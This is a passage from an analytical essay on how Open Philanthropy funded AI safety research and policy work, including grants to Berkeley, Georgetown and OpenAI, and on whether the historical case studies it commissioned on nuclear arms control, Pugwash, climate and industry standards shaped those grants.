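The grant had a clearer counterfactual impact than the call-for-proposals funding. Russell had about $2.1 million from three other sources, most of it spread over ten years, and did not plan to announce a centre without substantially more. He had applied for a large federal grant, but competition was strong and the decision was months away. Staff forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. They were evidently pleased with the result, and in January 2021 they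 renewed their support with nearly $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy had also paid a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, to help the centre.

### Professors and their students

Open Philanthropy also funded established machine-learning professors who were not yet known for work on safety. It presented its grant to Percy Liang at Stanford as one of several to leading AI researchers. The aims were "building a pipeline for younger researchers", making technical progress, and "further establishing AI safety research as a field". Liang planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the work, with about three graduate students. Staff disagreed with him about which problems mattered most, but left his agenda open and expected to settle the differences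 by talking.

The Montreal grant went to Yoshua Bengio and two professors at McGill University. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that Bengio's laboratory was already fairly well funded, and gave him $400,000 a year, which was all he said he could use productively for safety research. Many of the most talented people in machine learning passed through the laboratory before moving to other universities or companies, and staff hoped that some would take an interest in safety with them. The Olin Foundation had similarly started with a few elite law schools to promote law and economics, and others followed. Bengio later signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but it is not known whether the grant influenced him.

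In 2018 Open Philanthropy began a fellowship for doctoral students. It chose the first seven from more than 180 applicants, and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) records eight more from over 175. The five classes from 2018 to 2022 had 40 students in total and cost about $8.7 million. Fellows had a broad mandate to decide for themselves which research would be most valuable. Few of the first seven described their work as AI safety. One of the seven, Noam Brown, had built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker.

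According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), the programme was also meant to "foster a community", with gatherings once or twice a year. Teles had advised funders to treat networks as a by-product, and the fellowship partly followed this advice. It paid for students' degrees and left them free to choose their research, so they had good reasons to apply even if they didn't care about the gatherings.

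Workshops were cheap by comparison. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $6,771 for one at a leading machine-learning conference. Dewey also described a workshop that Open Philanthropy held for current and potential grantees to see what would happen if academics gave talks about AI alignment. He was happy with how quickly they took up the problems.

Dewey described the way Open Philanthropy worked with academics as "a really personal, hands-on approach". Staff first gave some professors small planning grants, such as $25,000 to Liang, so that they would have time to talk. He explained that Open Philanthropy's interests were slightly unusual and hard to communicate. Open Philanthropy was active in choosing the subject and the people, but fairly passive in choosing the research.

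### The Georgetown centre

Half of the money spent on AI risk by March 2019 went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI and national security. Muehlhauser investigated the grant less than two years after publishing his study of young fields, but Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) contains no argument from history.

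Staff based their case for the grant on the need for advice. They expected more frequent demands for government action on AI, and thought that national security officials were often too concerned with technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents. They also admired the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence services' research agency. They admitted that the grant might be premature, since nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well, and that the centre might lead to harmful early regulation by drawing attention to AI. Within their "hits-based" framework they still considered it "an excellent bet".

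Open Philanthropy had good precedents in the studies it had commissioned of how donors founded two Washington think tanks, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and the Center for Global Development. Bioethicists, too, had gained their influence by being ready when courts and commissions wanted advice. Muehlhauser knew that story well, and it may have affected his judgement. However, he told Inside Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy made the grant because staff had noticed a demand for AI policy advice in Washington over the previous couple of years. According to the same article, the idea came from Matheny, whereas a foundation director had thought of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

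Muehlhauser summed up the theory behind the AI grants by saying that things would probably go better if Open Philanthropy funded great people in the field than if it didn't. Two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total for the Georgetown centre to almost $102 million.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that was trying to build advanced AI itself. The sum was more than five times what the Berkeley centre had received. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Dewey called it "an unusual grant", and Open Philanthropy (2017) stated that the case for it depended more on this partnership than on what the money would fund.

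Staff reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a few leading laboratories would have far more influence over the outcome than organisations working only on risk. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. Close involvement with one of them would let Open Philanthropy encourage safety research there, get to know leading researchers and respond to unforeseen events. Much of the staff's other work aimed to help build a "general field and culture" that could react to many possible futures, and they thought the partnership with OpenAI was a good way to do this because of OpenAI's importance to AI as a whole.

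None of Muehlhauser's eight cases resembles the OpenAI grant. Their funders paid for institutes, university programmes, law firms and campaigns. A comparable funder in bioethics would have helped pay for a hospital's transplant programme and taken a seat on its board to oversee the ethics. The closest precedents elsewhere in Open Philanthropy's reading are the Green Revolution, in which the Rockefeller Foundation ran the plant breeding itself, and the contraceptive pill, for which Katharine McCormick funded early research. Both funders wanted to bring about a new technology, whereas Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to influence how carefully OpenAI developed one that it expected to arrive anyway.

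The history therefore gave little guidance on the hardest question, whether a donor with a board seat can restrain an organisation that has other sources of money. The early conservative law firms had yielded to the businesses that funded them, but they depended on that funding. OpenAI did not depend on Open Philanthropy. Staff counted this in the grant's favour because they disliked providing too much of any grantee's income, but it also meant that threatening to stop funding OpenAI would have had little effect.

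OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined the Georgetown centre, became a director that year. In November 2023 she and other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some people concerned about AI risk think that OpenAI has done more harm than good by speeding up competition. If they are right, the grant and the respectability that came with it may have done harm that a grant to a university would not have done.

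The grant also involved few people. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. Disclosure was the safeguard Karnofsky had proposed in his 2016 essay on hits-based giving.

### Specialist institutes and shared values

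The Hastings Center, an independent institute that helped to found bioethics, was a precedent for supporting organisations outside universities. Open Philanthropy's main grant to such an organisation went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that Karnofsky had criticised in 2012. In 2016 it gave the institute $500,000 despite "strong reservations". Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) explains that staff had doubted the value of the institute's approach compared with other research, and had found the technical quality of its work hard to judge. They nevertheless raised their support to $3.75 million over three years. *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records almost $2 million for Nick Bostrom's group, which was at Oxford but had similar ideas.

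Staff also looked for people who shared their aims. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave two researchers about $159,000 in scholarships to help grow the field by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" and valued Matheny's interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

Funding people who already care about a problem is a sensible way to deal with researchers who relabel their work, since such people are less likely to drift back to their old projects. But people who share a funder's values are also likely to share its blind spots. The professors at Stanford and Montreal partly offset this because they had built their reputations elsewhere and disagreed with Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers about what to study.

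### Calls for proposals in 2025 and after

Open Philanthropy later used the same methods on a much larger scale. By the spring of 2025, Open Philanthropy's programme page counted more than 320 AI grants worth over $450 million. It also listed three kinds of open call:

- **Technical safety:** research in 21 areas, with grants ranging from small sums for access to AI models to start-up money for new organisations.
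- **Governance:** six areas, including law, international governance and the policies of leading AI companies.
- **Capacity building:** several calls to increase the number of people who work on the risks and to help those who already do.

Dewey hadn't known how to build the strategy field, but the governance call suggests that it had become defined clearly enough for people to apply for work in it.

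Karnofsky hoped in 2018 that the field would become mainly academic, but it did not. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published soon after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, reports that AI companies and non-profits do a growing share of the research. Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to recipients working on the transition to transformative AI, including non-profits, universities and individual researchers. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models, and academics often have less access to them. But universities no longer treated the subject as fringe. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra called it "super, super hot" and said that academia had no shortage of students.

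### Did field-building create a closed community?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy made the best-known scholarly criticism in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members recruit newcomers, publish research that other members read, and carry the ideas into companies, universities and government, where they influence debates that affect everyone.

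Ahmed and colleagues studied web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography. Ahmed and colleagues opened with an imagined student who joins a campus reading group, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company, a path they said was close to one real people take. Among funders, they stressed the Future Fund, a short-lived grantmaker attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund made many grants in 2022 before the exchange went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy, a separate funder, had been paying for the same sort of community since 2015.

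Ahmed and colleagues' method is good at showing how the parts of a community reinforce each other. It can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields, because they chose not to study parallel communities in depth. Members of the Mont Pèlerin Society and the scholars the Olin Foundation supported also had shared beliefs, overlapping donors and their own meetings. The study doesn't establish whether the AI safety community's views on AI risk are right.

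Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, traced AI safety's culture to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, whose members wrote most of the influential early work although few of them had technical backgrounds in AI. They think this culture partly explains why critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that more than 80% of collaborations on papers stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. This supports the charge that AI safety is insular, but the finding applies to AI ethics too.

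According to Transformer, language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, often rediscovered existing methods because they did not engage with mainstream conferences. Transformer also reported that when David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, some answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The argument for insularity is speed, since even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper.

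Training programmes may pass the habit on. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) judges that the field's fellowships train junior researchers effectively but reflect the field's "methodological insularity". It also notes that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder that wants many new researchers for its money will therefore tend to get technical ones. *Whose Safety?* (2026) similarly complains that the evaluations AI developers choose help determine which research is fundable.

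A more academic field would not necessarily have been more independent. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists also constrain mainstream computer science. They wrote this in an introduction to the special issue in which the study appeared, which Hendrix quotes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). Open Philanthropy's grants at least gave some researchers another source of money.

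Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have replied to Ahmed and colleagues directly. The closest thing to a reply came years earlier, when staff praised the panel behind the 2015 call for judging proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academia or the existing safety field. In their own review two years later, staff counted eight grants to effective altruists who might have done the work anyway, so the earlier praise seems a little generous. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, so it funded one of the more detailed criticisms, but this also shows how hard it is to find a commentator on AI safety whom it does not fund.

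### Would the grants have been different without the history?

The early grants matched the historical methods closely, but this is weak evidence that staff got the methods from history. Muehlhauser called them "obvious", and funders use obvious methods whether or not they have studied history. Musk and the Future of Life Institute had announced their call for proposals before Open Philanthropy offered any money. DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, were already paying for Russell's research. Universities and companies had long offered doctoral fellowships in machine learning.

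A grant modeled on the history that other funders would have overlooked would be better evidence. Two possible models are the Hartford Foundation's work on medical licensing exams and the conservative donors' change of course after the Horowitz Report. The main AI grants of 2015 to 2019 include no clear counterpart to either. Staff did review their own work critically, as with the 2015 call, but GiveWell was already doing that before the History of Philanthropy project began.

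The Berkeley grant is the only one for which staff wrote that the history had informed them, and even then it was a fourth argument for funding a professor they already wanted to support.

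## What did cases on nuclear weapons, climate and industry standards add to AI policy work?

The commissioned studies of American laws barely touch on how governments that distrust each other can agree on limits, which is a problem in AI policy. Open Philanthropy had three histories closer to this problem: Rubinson's on the Pugwash conferences and on nuclear nonproliferation, and Bentley Allan's review of how climate change became a matter for governments. In 2023 it also paid for studies of safety standards in other industries, which were meant for AI policy from the start. Together, these histories and studies gave staff a persuasive example of what prepared experts can do in a crisis, but there is little sign that they changed any particular grant.

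### Securing the Soviet arsenal

Rubinson (2021) examines philanthropy's role in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing the threat from existing ones. Open Philanthropy had known about one case in that history since 2013, when Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* reviewed what participants, foundations and scholars had written about the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

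In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed, and the country began to break up. Soviet nuclear weapons were located in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. If the last three had kept theirs, they would have had the third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals in the world. Senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev soon after the coup and came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under control. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending defence money on this and on humanitarian aid. The White House gave them little support, and many in Congress saw the plan as a handout to an enemy, so Nunn and Aspin had to withdraw it.

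A few weeks later Congress passed a bill with many of the same provisions. By then Nunn had found a Republican partner, Senator Richard Lugar. David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation, had arranged for Ashton Carter, who led a Harvard team working on the Soviet arsenal, to brief them both. Carnegie and the MacArthur Foundation had funded the task force behind Carter's report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. Carter briefed a larger group a few days later and worked with the senators' staff on the bill. Several senators who had opposed the earlier plan changed sides. Nunn and Lugar called it the fastest reversal of a bill's fortunes they had ever seen.

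The failed bill is a rough control, because it shows what happened without the report. But other things also changed in those weeks. The new bill had a sponsor from each party, and four Soviet analysts had come to Washington to ask for help storing and dismantling the weapons. According to a dissertation that Soskis cites, these visitors did more than anyone else to convince the key senators that the matter was urgent. Nunn was also worried about the weapons before he saw any foundation-funded research.

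Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed something similar without the report, but almost certainly not as quickly. The foundations may therefore have sped it up by a matter of months. Those months could still have mattered a great deal, since the Soviet Union dissolved that December. By 2009 the programme had helped eliminate 7,514 warheads, 768 long-range missiles and 155 bombers. A later *Case study* of the people behind the programme notes that it still runs inside the US Defense Department and now covers biological risks too.

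The cost to the foundations is much less clear. Carnegie began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and it and MacArthur funded arms control research for about a decade before anyone needed the report. The W. Alton Jones Foundation also funded such research. Soskis had not worked out how much they spent in total, so nobody can estimate a return on the money, and his sources said too little about how the grants had shaped the field. Some of the experts did later run the government programme themselves, since Carter and his colleague William Perry both took senior posts in President Clinton's Defense Department. Carnegie kept funding the subject, and in 2004 made its first grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that Nunn helped to found (Carnegie Corporation, 2012).

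People who work in the field tend to credit philanthropy with even more. Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes of a conversation with Carl Robichaud, who worked on nuclear grants at Carnegie, list the theory of deterrence and the Nunn-Lugar programme among the advances that philanthropy influenced. Krepon argues in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that philanthropy was central to arms control, and that nobody had a theory of it until academics developed one around 1961. Robichaud was speaking for a funder, though, and Krepon wrote a book on the subject with MacArthur's help.

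A Wilson Center publication reports that others in the field think many funded projects barely changed the policies of states with nuclear weapons. It also says that in the 1990s the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations saw few opportunities for grants to make a difference, and withdrew. One of the two, which had helped pay for the research behind Nunn-Lugar, therefore came to doubt that it could repeat that success.

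### Who paid for Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament began in 1957 as private meetings. Karnofsky, quoting Rubinson's review, described how hard they were to fund. One of the founders, probably the physicist Joseph Rotblat, wrote to wealthy people in several countries and got mostly refusals and small gifts. Eventually the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton each offered to host a conference at a place of his choosing. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer and met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where he had a lodge. Kraft and Sachse (2020) report that 22 scientists attended that first meeting.

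Eaton was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the whole group. The scientists also disliked his love of publicity and his wanting to speak at the conferences. They eventually dropped him as a sponsor and then struggled to replace his money.

In 1963 the American branch estimated that it needed $50,000 a year (about $410,000 in 2019 dollars), and in most years it got roughly half of that. In October 1965 it had $12,418 in hand and expected another $5,000 from a foundation, but faced $26,450 in upcoming bills. It survived partly because the Ford Foundation began to help, at one point giving about $20,000 a year. The shortage also affected who took part, because scientists from distant countries often couldn't afford the fare.

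### What the meetings changed

Rubinson's review connects Pugwash with two treaties in particular. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles. For both treaties, the review cites people closely involved in the negotiations who directly credited the Pugwash conferences. It also reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Two of Gorbachev's advisers, Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, had attended Pugwash meetings. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

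The missile treaty case has the clearest mechanism. American scientists argued that missile defences would push the other side to build more missiles, an idea that many Soviet officials at first found strange. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a later study on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the talks let the two sides build relationships and exchange arguments. Some of the Soviet scientists changed their minds and then influenced policymakers at home. One reader found this fairly convincing but pointed out that it is hard to reconstruct a decision a secretive government made 50 years ago.

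The evidence for the wider claims is mostly testimony. Negotiators and leaders have little reason to withhold praise from people who wanted peace, and they may not know what else changed their colleagues' minds. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had their own strong reasons to agree to a test ban in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and years of public fear about fallout. Rubinson (2019) notes in *Pugwash literature review* that the meetings were private and that the organisation was complex and has no institutional archive. Historians have also paid little attention to its funding.

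Opinions on Pugwash's influence differ widely. Coefficient Giving now summarises Rubinson as finding that the meetings likely contributed significantly to greater international cooperation and, ultimately, disarmament. But Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, note that the group has a large reputation given its "modest impact on world politics". Pugwash probably helped to spread some important arguments, especially the one about missile defence, but nobody has shown that either treaty would have failed without it.

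Karnofsky thought the review made a "fairly strong case", though he wanted more detailed evidence than a literature review can give. He concluded that, if the claims are right, a group that struggled to raise small sums, mostly from philanthropists, reduced the risk of nuclear war. But total giving has grown so much since then that he found it hard to imagine an influential series of conferences between top scientists lacking $500,000 a year today. A similar opportunity might therefore not exist. Money may also not have been the only constraint, since Pugwash needed scientists whom leaders trusted and both governments would allow to travel.

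### Climate change and the long wait for a treaty

Allan, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote his review for a different cause. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Bentley Allan on March 25, 2014* (2014), staff wanted lessons for governing geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming. Fewer than ten major laboratories then worked on geoengineering, which Allan compared to climate science in about 1970. He warned that a geoengineering agreement might take more than 30 years at the pace of climate policy.

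*The Emergence of Climate Change as a Global Problem* (Allan, 2014) summarises more than a dozen books and papers. In the 1960s scientists first modelled how human emissions could warm the planet, and in 1979 an American expert panel predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. A 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, produced the first international scientific consensus. In 1992 governments signed a framework convention with no commitments to cut emissions, and in 1997 they signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set targets for rich countries. Allan judged Kyoto a failure because it was unenforceable in practice. He estimated that it took about 40 years to get from early research to Kyoto.

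Nine or ten scientists started the political process by organising the Villach conference, and a core group of them kept up the pressure. In 1988 the same circle helped to organise a conference in Toronto that called for a 20% cut in emissions. Governments, led by the United States, disliked losing control of the subject. That year they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, partly so that they could choose the experts themselves.

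Allan found that better science did not explain the timing. According to one paper he reviewed, climate science in 1985 was as advanced as the science of the ozone layer, which had just led to a framework treaty. Strong international measures on ozone came only 14 years after the first scientific warning. Action on climate change took much longer because it required rebuilding energy industries and getting developing countries to cooperate.

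He also concluded that governments could not act on a warning alone, because they needed to know what each policy would cost and what an agreement might look like. He thought think tanks and other bodies that pass information between scientists and politicians could speed this up. Carter had played that role for Nunn and Lugar, with a draft policy ready when they needed one.

The review covers how governments came to act and barely mentions philanthropy. The main exception is a private scientific conference that the Conservation Foundation hosted in 1963. The review therefore gives grantmakers little guidance on what to fund, apart from the idea that a few well-placed experts can get a problem noticed long before anyone is ready to solve it.

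### The call for studies of industry standards

By 2023, millions of people were using AI companies' products, and Karnofsky had turned to the more immediate question of how an industry comes to follow voluntary safety rules. On 26 May he asked for paid case studies in *Seeking paid case studies on standards*. He used "standard" to mean a published set of guidelines that companies can follow to reduce harm. Under an AI standard, a company might test whether its system can do a particular dangerous thing, and not release it until certain protections are in place.

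Karnofsky hoped that standards would start out voluntary and become more binding over time. Companies might sign up because they agreed with the guidelines, wanted good publicity, or expected regulation and preferred a version they could accept. Once they had signed, backing out would have drawbacks for them. Governments might later turn the standards into law, as they had in other industries.

He asked for cases that shared difficult features with AI:

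- high stakes, as with nuclear plants, airlines and dangerous germs
- risks that take skill to assess, with auditors who may have to work against the company, as in finance
- rules that depend on test results, so that stronger signs of danger trigger stronger protections
- a motive beyond profit, since standards for product quality have a commercial reason to exist and safeguards against catastrophe may not
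- failures as well as successes, such as the agencies whose credit ratings missed major risks before the financial crisis

The last item matters because most of the earlier History of Philanthropy cases had succeeded.

Karnofsky had already done one short study of farm animal welfare himself, based on a conversation with Bollard. He learned that the first version of a standard can set its level of ambition for years, because people who revise it try to keep the companies that have already joined. Bollard also thought that protesters who took no part in writing the standards had helped get companies to adopt them. Even without formal audits, a company that promises to comply risks a fraud claim if a whistleblower shows that it hasn't. Bollard suggested meeting affected companies early, and Karnofsky passed this advice on to people working on AI standards, which is the clearest documented case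 of a historical lesson reaching people who worked on AI policy.

The studies were quick and cheap. Karnofsky offered at least $75 an hour for up to 50 hours, or $3,750 per study at the basic rate, and recommended that Open Philanthropy make the payments. He wanted 10 to 50 pages with clear citations, and did not require expertise in the subject. Soskis's study of the Affordable Care Act had taken 36 interviews, but Karnofsky's writers could rely on books and web searches. He accepted this lighter research because he thought standards usually take a long time to develop and AI might not leave enough time.

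### What came back

In *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (June 2024), Karnofsky reported that he had received several dozen studies and found them "informative and helpful". The public list has 40 entries, including a few written for other projects or without payment.

| Industry | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, biology and chemicals | 8 | Drug development, Canadian rules on dangerous germs, security at chemical plants |
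| Nuclear | 6 | International inspections, regulation of American power plants |
| Finance | 5 | International bank rules, stress tests, security of card payments |
| Aviation | 4 | The US Federal Aviation Administration, safety audits of airlines |
| Information security | 2 | American and international security standards |
| Environment | 2 | Certified forests, the European Union's eco-management scheme |
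| Other | 13 | Fair trade, car crash tests, doping controls in boxing, precautions against germs from the Moon |

Rubinson and Robichaud connect this list to the earlier nuclear work. Rubinson wrote about nuclear safety standards, and Robichaud wrote about why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. Moritz von Knebel wrote six of the 40 entries.

Karnofsky published the list without conclusions. He had hoped to write up his reflections but had not found the time, so there is no public account of which lessons he accepted. Open Philanthropy had also failed to publish its promised summary of philanthropic history in 2016. In both cases, outsiders can read the source material but don't know how it affected anyone's judgement.

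### The banking example

One of the finished studies, *Scaling and sustaining standards*, covers the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Conrad Kunadu spent about six weeks on it and thanked Open Philanthropy for sponsoring the work and Karnofsky for early comments.

In 1974 a German bank, Herstatt, collapsed after bad bets on the dollar, and American banks lost money because the two countries' rules did not fit together. Central bankers from a group of rich countries set up a committee in response. The committee issued its first capital standard in 1988, after pressure from the United States, which feared that laxer rules were giving Japanese banks an advantage. That standard was too simple to control risk well. The committee replaced it in 2004 and again in 2010, after the financial crisis. More than 100 jurisdictions have now adopted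 the rules in some form.

Kunadu drew 27 lessons from this history. He called constant consultation and consensus-building the cornerstone of the accords' success, although they took many years. Earlier bank failures also helped by convincing regulators that they had to act, as did the choice of founding countries, a small group that held most of the world's banking capital.

He called his advice on AI speculative. He did not want to prioritise an international AI standard of this kind until there was more agreement about the risks, and he expected it to do worse than Basel unless smaller accidents came first as warnings. He also warned against counting on standards to delay dangerous AI, because building consensus takes a long time. But he thought voluntary standards could be very useful for assembling the people and organisations that later rules would need.

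### Did any of it reach AI grants or policies?

The nuclear history has the most direct link to AI grants. Muehlhauser opened his December 2020 account of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants with the break-up of the Soviet Union and the Nunn-Lugar programme. This suggests that he saw the foundations' early support for arms control experts as a precedent for what Open Philanthropy was doing. But he was explaining grants already made, including the 2019 grant to the Georgetown centre, and he could have got the story from Soskis's review, the Casebook or a draft of Rubinson's study. So the account is good evidence that the history helped staff explain their strategy, but not that it led them to that strategy.

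The Pugwash review has a weaker link to AI. Karnofsky found the case interesting for reducing global catastrophic risks, which Open Philanthropy considers to include AI, but he did not mention AI in his post. Coefficient Giving's inventory lists both of Rubinson's studies and Allan's review without connecting them to AI. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have cited Allan's review for any AI grant, which is unsurprising because it had requested the review to help with geoengineering.

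Karnofsky commissioned the standards studies for AI policy, but it is hard to find a rule or company commitment that cites them. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, four months after his call for the studies, which left most authors barely enough time to finish. The policy was similar in form to what Karnofsky had described, with tests for dangerous abilities that trigger stronger protections. He and the company's staff may have developed the idea together, since they were in close contact. The people he thanked in his call included Daniela Amodei, who is his wife and Anthropic's president.

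Part of the wider plan has happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, so their commitments fell far short of normal practice in dangerous industries. New laws increasingly require companies to report on these frameworks, so voluntary promises are leading to regulation, as Karnofsky had hoped. If Bollard's point about first drafts holds for AI, these weak early commitments could be hard to correct.

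### How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

The Nunn-Lugar programme worked partly because governments owned the weapons. Congress could offer money, the governments that had inherited the arsenal could accept it, and contractors could then move the warheads. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems and expect to profit from them, so a government paid to give up dangerous AI would have little to hand over.

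Ownership also affects what a network of scientists can do. A Soviet physicist who came home from a Pugwash meeting with a new argument could take it to officials who controlled the missiles. An AI researcher who persuades a minister still has to wait for a law, and the companies can lobby against it. Many AI researchers work for the companies, though, and can sometimes influence a release directly, whereas few physicists had direct influence over missiles.

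AI also involves more parties than the 1972 treaty, which needed only two signatures, because AI companies compete within countries as well as across borders. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to download, so a later agreement couldn't recall every copy. But only a few companies can afford to train the most capable systems, which makes AI closer to banking in the 1970s than to climate change. Rules for those companies would cover most of the immediate danger, at least until the cost of training fell.

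Arms control also dealt with things that inspectors could count. Governments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests largely because these were harder to tell from earthquakes. No equivalent exists for AI. One reader, commenting on Karnofsky's call *Seeking paid case studies on standards*, pointed out that nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. The reader asked for cases of industries that had written standards while still confused about what safety required. Such cases would test the comparison better than aviation or nuclear power, where engineers had decades of accidents to learn from.

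The parallel holds best for outside expertise. Carter's team was useful in 1991 because foundations had paid for years of work on a subject that Congress had not yet made urgent, and because he worked for a university rather than a weapons maker. Governments have a similar, perhaps greater, need for independent advice on AI, since many of the people who understand the systems best work for the companies that sell them. A foundation can pay for independent experts regardless of who owns the technology. But Carter also needed Senator Nunn, who already cared about the problem and had the standing to pass a law, and a grant to a research centre does not secure that kind of political support.

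## Were the chosen cases representative?

The cases were not representative. Open Philanthropy and its historians mostly studied successes, most of them American, and Karnofsky admitted more than once that the cases were selective. How much this matters depends on what a funder wants to learn. A study of a success can show how a foundation did something and that a very large effect is possible, but not how often other foundations did the same thing and failed.

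### How a case got in

The Casebook came first. Fleishman and his co-authors set out to describe "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900, so they left out failures. In his 2012 post, which Open Philanthropy later republished, Karnofsky noticed that the book favoured large foundations. One chapter named only the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation in its headline, although three others had paid for the project earlier. He also thought the book favoured novelty over results. A chapter on the same foundation praised its unusual way of funding three programmes but left out the evidence that they worked.

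The list favours large foundations, so many of its successes would come from a few of the largest however much luck was involved. This weakens Karnofsky's 2016 argument that such a concentration meant the successes were probably not luck.

Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that staff then took "some of the more interesting-seeming ones" and paid historians to find out whether philanthropy had really been that effective. This was a serious check, and in the case of health care for the homeless it reduced the foundations' share of the credit. But it could only catch false successes, because a historian who investigates a famous win won't come across the similar projects that nobody remembers.

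Notes from an early meeting give some idea of how staff chose among the possible cases. On 2 May 2013 Hassenfeld and a colleague asked ten outsiders, mostly journalists, for examples of philanthropists who had tried to influence policy, "successfully or unsuccessfully". According to GiveWell's *A conversation about the history of philanthropic efforts to change government policy* (2013), those present named at least five failures:

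- the recent climate bill
- the Ford Foundation's support for the community control movement
- the first push for campaign finance reform, in 1993
- President Clinton's health plan
- lawsuits against zoning rules that kept poorer people out of New Jersey suburbs

They also discussed health reform under President Obama, same-sex marriage and the fall in the price of HIV drugs. Open Philanthropy later published full studies of these three. It did not commission a separate study of any of the five failures, though the climate bill and the Clinton plan come up in the study of the Affordable Care Act.

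For the 2017 report, Muehlhauser looked for candidate cases in Open Philanthropy's earlier work, including Karnofsky's spreadsheet of the Casebook, and in the *Almanac of American Philanthropy*, another collection that celebrates donors' achievements. He also asked colleagues and drew on his own knowledge. He chose mostly by how closely a field resembled AI risk research as staff saw it in mid-2016, and by whether there seemed to be good sources on its history.

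Choosing cases because they resemble AI safety is reasonable, since the resemblance existed before anyone knew the outcome. A researcher could list every small, young field of 1970 that resembled AI safety as it was in 2016, then find out what became of each. Choosing cases because good sources exist favours fields that succeeded. Historians write books about fields that became important, and sometimes about ones that became notorious, but rarely about fields that faded away early.

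### What the list contains

Coefficient Giving's inventory lists nine case studies that Open Philanthropy commissioned directly, three pieces by Urban Institute authors, and Muehlhauser's report on eight fields. That makes 20 cases if each field counts as one.

| Group | Cases | Succeeded or grew | Failed or stayed small | No single outcome | Mainly American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned directly | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
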